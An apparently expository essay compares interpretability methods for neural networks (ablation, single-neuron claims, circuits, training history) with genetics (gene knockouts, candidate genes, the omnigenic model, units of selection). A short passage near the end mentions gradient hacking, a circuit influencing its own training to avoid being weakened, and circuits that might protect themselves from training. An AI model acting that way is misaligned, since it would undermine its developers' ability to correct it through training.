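In a knockout experiment, geneticists disable a gene and see how the organism differs from a normal one. Ablation follows the same logic and has the same weakness, because a part can be important even if removing it changes nothing.

One reason is that the experiment may not create the conditions in which the part matters. About 80% of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time with no obvious effect on growth in a rich broth. But *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (Hillenmeyer et al., 2008) tested the strains under many kinds of stress and found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. Similarly, a neuron that seems useless on English prose might be essential for Korean or computer code.

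Another reason is redundancy. If either of two genes can do a job, disabling one has little effect, so geneticists have to disable both to discover what the pair does. The six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" are similarly redundant, since removing any one of them barely changed the prediction.

An organism may also compensate for a lost gene by changing how it uses its other genes. Rossi and colleagues (2015) studied a zebrafish gene involved in forming blood vessels. Temporarily blocking the gene's activity caused severe defects, but most fish with a permanently disabled copy developed normally because other genes had become more active. Self-repair after ablation is different, since it happens within a single run and changes no weights. A network would compensate the way the zebrafish did only if someone trained it further after the ablation.

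Gene knockouts and ablations differ most in when they happen. A conventional knockout affects an organism throughout its development, while an ablation affects a network that has already finished training. The equivalent of a knockout would be to delete a neuron before training the network. This would probably reveal very little, because the neurons in a layer start with random weights and are interchangeable, so another neuron could learn the same job. Ablation is more like giving an adult animal a drug that blocks one protein. It is better than a knockout for learning what a part does now, but it can't show whether the network needed that part to learn.

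### "The gene for" and "the neuron for"

Fruit flies have a gene called *white*, which makes a protein that carries the raw materials for pigment into cells. Flies with a normal copy have red eyes, and flies without a working copy have white ones. The gene is named after the effect of losing it, so someone who read the name as a description of its function would wrongly conclude that it makes eyes white.

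Another fly gene, *eyeless*, passes a stronger test, which involves both disabling the gene and activating it. Flies with a faulty copy have small eyes or none, and when researchers switched the gene on in a developing leg, an eye grew there. Even so, these results don't explain how an eye is built. The gene starts a process that involves a great many other genes, and the explanation lies in what those genes do.

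"The neuron for X" has the same limits. Forcing neuron 271 of layer 7 to an extreme value made Qwen3-8B claim to be a smallpox virus, but this result is weaker than the one for *eyeless*, because nobody has shown that the model needs the neuron to talk about smallpox. Even if the model did need it, the neuron would only be a difference-maker. To give a mechanism, researchers would have to say what activates the neuron in ordinary runs and how later parts turn its output into words. Morcos and Leavitt argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field has relied too much on intuition, including about what single neurons mean, and that this has sometimes led to misleading conclusions.

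The phrase also suggests a generality that neurons lack. Fruit flies normally have the gene *white* at the same place on the same chromosome, so a discovery about it applies to the whole species. Neuron 271 of layer 7 has its role only in Qwen3-8B and its close descendants. If Alibaba retrained the same design from a different random start, another neuron would probably have that role, if any did.

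Comparing whole circuits with networks of genes is more informative. Genes can switch one another on and off, and biologists have found that small wiring patterns recur. In one, the toggle switch, two genes inhibit each other and each promotes its own activity, so a small lead for one grows until the other is off. Olah finds much the same pattern in InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads facing left or right, with the loop unrolled across successive layers. If the comparison holds, evidence for a left-facing head should suppress the detectors for right-facing ones. Another recurring pattern, in which many neurons are rotated or reflected versions of one another, can simplify some early vision circuits as much as fiftyfold. But many of the methods biologists use to find such patterns assume that most possible connections are absent, which usually isn't true of a neural network.

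### From candidate genes to thousands of variants

Human geneticists once expected to find a few important genes behind most traits. According to Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, estimated that about twelve genes were involved in diabetes and expected researchers to find them all within two years. A 1999 study proposed that at least 15 locations in the genome were involved in autism, which seemed strikingly high at the time.

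Researchers studying the genetics of depression usually chose a *candidate gene* that seemed biologically relevant and compared people with different versions of it. The most popular was a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many studies found an effect, and when others failed to replicate it, some researchers proposed that the gene mattered only for people who had experienced stress. In a review of 103 studies of such interactions between genes and environment, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempted replications. The median study had 345 participants, but reliably detecting even the strongest effect in a later, much larger study would have required about 34,000. When researchers tested 18 popular candidate genes in samples of up to 443,264 people, these genes were no more associated with depression than other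 genes.

Genome-wide association studies test common variants across the whole genome for a statistical association with a trait, rather than choosing genes in advance. For height, an early study found 697 locations that together accounted for 16% of the variation between people. Boyle and colleagues showed that weaker signals continued far below the usual significance threshold. They estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height, and that the median variant in the genome is associated with a difference of 0.14 millimetres. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, 2022) later studied 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants, in regions covering about a fifth of the genome.

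To explain this pattern, Boyle and colleagues proposed the *omnigenic model*:

1. A modest number of *core genes* affect a trait directly.
2. Genes regulate one another through a densely connected network, so almost any gene active in the relevant cells is only a few steps from a core gene.
3. Changing one of these *peripheral genes* therefore usually has a small effect on the trait.
4. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their small effects can add up to most of the inherited variation.

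*Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) gave the model a mathematical form, which shows why peripheral genes can matter so much when they regulate many core genes at once. Suppose a trait depends on the total activity of 100 core genes. A variant that changes the activity of one core gene by 1 unit changes the total by 1. A variant in a peripheral gene that regulates all 100 might change each by only 0.05, but if the changes go in the same direction, the total changes by 5.

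Later work supports much of this. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* found that peripheral genes have widespread effects on core genes, and *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that thousands of variants influence even a relatively simple trait such as blood urate levels. Critics accepted that the effects are widely spread but doubted that the idea of a small set of core genes is useful. Boyle and colleagues themselves allow that some diseases may have no core genes.

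### Are a network's behaviours as widely spread?

The few behaviours that researchers have measured vary greatly in how many components they depend on. Shilov and colleagues needed only ten neurons, out of about 86,000 in the same layers, to keep Llama-3.1-8B's predictions after "an" almost unchanged. If the behaviour were spread across neurons as widely as height is across genes, removing the rest should have seriously damaged it, even if each neuron mattered only slightly. The circuit for choosing an indirect object in GPT-2 small is less concentrated. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%, and researchers needed dozens more components to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

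These cases may not be typical, because researchers find concentrated behaviours more easily. Geneticists likewise found the single gene behind cystic fibrosis long before they understood height, and that disease was a poor guide to most other traits. Shilov and colleagues could account for even one layer's contribution on only about a tenth of new prompts. The remaining behaviours could be much more widely spread, or their method could have missed the relevant groups.

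Effects might spread widely in a transformer because neurons and heads write to a running list that later parts read. The route from one part to another can therefore be even shorter than the few steps between two genes. But a connection has no effect unless both ends are active. Turner and colleagues recall that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Boyle and colleagues found a similar limit in genetics, where variants in DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contribute little or nothing to a disease.

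A more basic problem is that circuit studies and genome-wide studies measure different things. A genome-wide study measures which genetic differences between people correlate with differences in a trait. Even a gene essential for life contributes nothing to this variation if everyone has the same version. A circuit study removes parts of one network, which is closer to knocking out a gene. Boyle and colleagues expect core genes to have the largest effects when mutations damage them, even though those genes account for only a small share of ordinary variation.

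The same network could therefore look concentrated by one measure and widely spread by the other. The six neurons for "an" have about 74,000 weights between them, out of 8 billion. Imagine making many copies of the model and adding a little independent random noise to every weight in each copy. Suppose that a given amount of noise in one of the 74,000 weights changes the prediction 100 times as much as the same noise in any other weight. Variance grows with the square of the effect, so the share of the variation due to the six neurons would be roughly

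$$\frac{74{,}000 \times 100^2}{74{,}000 \times 100^2 + 8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

The other 92% would come from the rest of the model, even though the six neurons perform most of the computation. Nobody seems to have done this experiment on a well-understood circuit, but it would be a fairer comparison with height than counting heads is.

The failure of candidate genes is therefore not evidence that a network's behaviours are widely spread. Its clearest lesson is that someone who picks a neuron because its label sounds relevant, tests it on a few dozen prompts and reports only a positive result repeats the mistakes of candidate-gene research. Testing every neuron avoids the biased choice but requires a much stricter threshold. If a researcher tested all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B at a 5% significance threshold, about 22,000 would pass even if none had any effect. *The Dead Salmons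 of AI Interpretability* traces the dead salmon's apparent brain activity to the same failure to correct for the number of tests.

*Omnigenic Model* (Boyle et al., 2017), a reply to commentators, says that geneticists can no longer expect every variant affecting disease risk to have a straightforward mechanistic effect on the disease. For neural networks, this suggests describing the core of a circuit in detail and the rest statistically, provided someone has measured how much the rest matters.

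### Does training select features?

Some evolutionary biologists treat the gene, rather than the organism, as what natural selection acts on. Olah suggests that features or circuits might play this role during training. Several neurons may begin by detecting similar things, until one does it best and the others shift to different tasks, much as one version of a gene displaces the others. Olah also compares the network to an ecosystem in which features are species competing for niches. If two circuits provide overlapping information, the better one gradually weakens the pressure on the other to grow, until training reuses the weaker circuit's neurons for something else. Olah has low confidence in the first idea and presents both as speculative.

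A small example shows when this should happen. Suppose two circuits supply the same information, and their contributions should add up to 1. Each passes its signal through two weights of equal size $z_i$ and contributes $s_i z_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the quality of its signal. If $e$ is the remaining error, a small training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta z_i \propto z_i\,(s_i e - \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which is a common part of training. A circuit therefore grows in proportion to its current size, as a population does, and a better signal makes it grow faster.

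Suppose the first circuit has a quality of 1 and the second 0.8, and all the weights start at 0.1. Without a penalty, both circuits stop growing when the error reaches zero, and the second still supplies about a quarter of the output. With a penalty of 0.01, the first stops growing when the error falls to 0.01. At that point the second circuit's growth rate is $0.8 \times 0.01 - 0.01 = -0.002$, so it shrinks until it disappears. In this example, competition eliminates the weaker circuit only because large weights are penalized.

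Training resembles natural selection only to a limited extent. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues note in *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) that Darwinian evolution needs heritable variation for selection to act on. Features don't reproduce, and ordinary training keeps no population of slightly different networks to choose from. Training also changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error, whereas mutations don't arise because they would be useful.

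The absence of recombination matters even more for the idea of a unit. In species that reproduce sexually, each generation breaks up the parents' combinations of genes, but a short stretch of DNA usually survives intact. This is much of the reason for treating genes as units of selection. Ordinary training doesn't break networks into pieces and reassemble them, so it provides no similar way to tell where one feature ends and the next begins. The nearest equivalent is dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training so that each has to work with a changing set of others. Its inventors partly justified it by comparing it to sexual reproduction.

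Some genes also spread despite making the animal less healthy, by getting into more than the usual half of its sperm or eggs. In a network, training adjusts every weight along the gradient of the same overall error, so a circuit that increases the error should normally shrink. A circuit could avoid this only by influencing how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) used to find the comparison with genes more persuasive, treating circuits as units of selection, including ones that might protect themselves from training, and thinking that the remaining task was to define their boundaries. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* gives the clearest account of what is wrong with this picture, and concludes that defining the boundaries is the hard part. The theory's predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts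 as its environment, and the obvious answers don't seem consistent.

For example, suppose two circuits both rely on one attention head, and training makes the first circuit unnecessary. If the head belongs to the first circuit, it should disappear under the theory. If it belongs to the second circuit, or is a unit of its own, it should survive. But anyone can explain either result afterwards by redrawing the boundary between the circuits. CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes first finding groups of parts that training strengthens and weakens together, then defining circuits from them. This is a more promising use of the analogy because the data could show that no clear groups exist. The idea that features compete is still useful, but we can't use it to determine what the features are.

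### Explaining a part by its history

In the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra criticises researchers for studying trained models as if they had appeared in their final form. A biologist who ignored evolution would struggle to explain why people have an appendix, and Saphra thinks researchers who ignore training may likewise misread what they find in a network.

Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition shows what studying a network's training history can add. Their network first memorised the sums in its training data and only much later, apparently suddenly, became able to do new ones. By measuring the circular representations throughout training, they found that the general algorithm had been growing gradually before performance on new sums improved. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers. This is a good example of the competition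 Olah described, and a penalty on large weights helped determine the outcome. Examining only the finished network would have shown how it adds, but not that it had earlier relied on memorised answers.

A network's training history can also explain parts that no longer do much. Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond far more to one class of picture than to the rest, yet ablating them may do little harm. Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training*, found that these neurons appear in the first few passes through the data and then become less common. Ablating them did more damage early in training than later. Preventing them from forming early also left the network worse at the end of training, whereas suppressing them later made little difference. The ones that remain seem to be mostly left over from an earlier stage, though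 someone who saw only the finished network might assume that it uses them to recognise each class.

Such experiments are closer to a gene knockout than ablation is, because they change what can develop, while ablation alters a finished model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Saphra and colleagues studied language models in which some attention heads learn to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Discouraging this pattern during training prevented the models from developing certain grammatical abilities. But discouraging it only briefly could make a model better overall, apparently because the pattern competes with other useful things the model could learn.

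Some researchers hope that the history of a system will be easier to understand than the system itself. In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador suggest that people might recover the brain's design by asking how a genome must specify it, rather than by taking the brain apart. Their argument depends on the genomic bottleneck, which rules out most ways of building a brain. The code that trains a language model is short too, but the model's development also depends on trillions of tokens of text, so the same reasoning rules out much less.

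A part's origin also doesn't determine its present role. Feathers may have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly, and a circuit could change its use in the same way. Researchers first described induction heads as copying repeated text, but those in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit mainly signal a position. These heads may have learned to copy first and acquired the other role later, or learned both together. Ablating them in copies of the model saved at different points in training could show whether one role came first. Researchers would still have to experiment on the finished model to find out what the heads do there.
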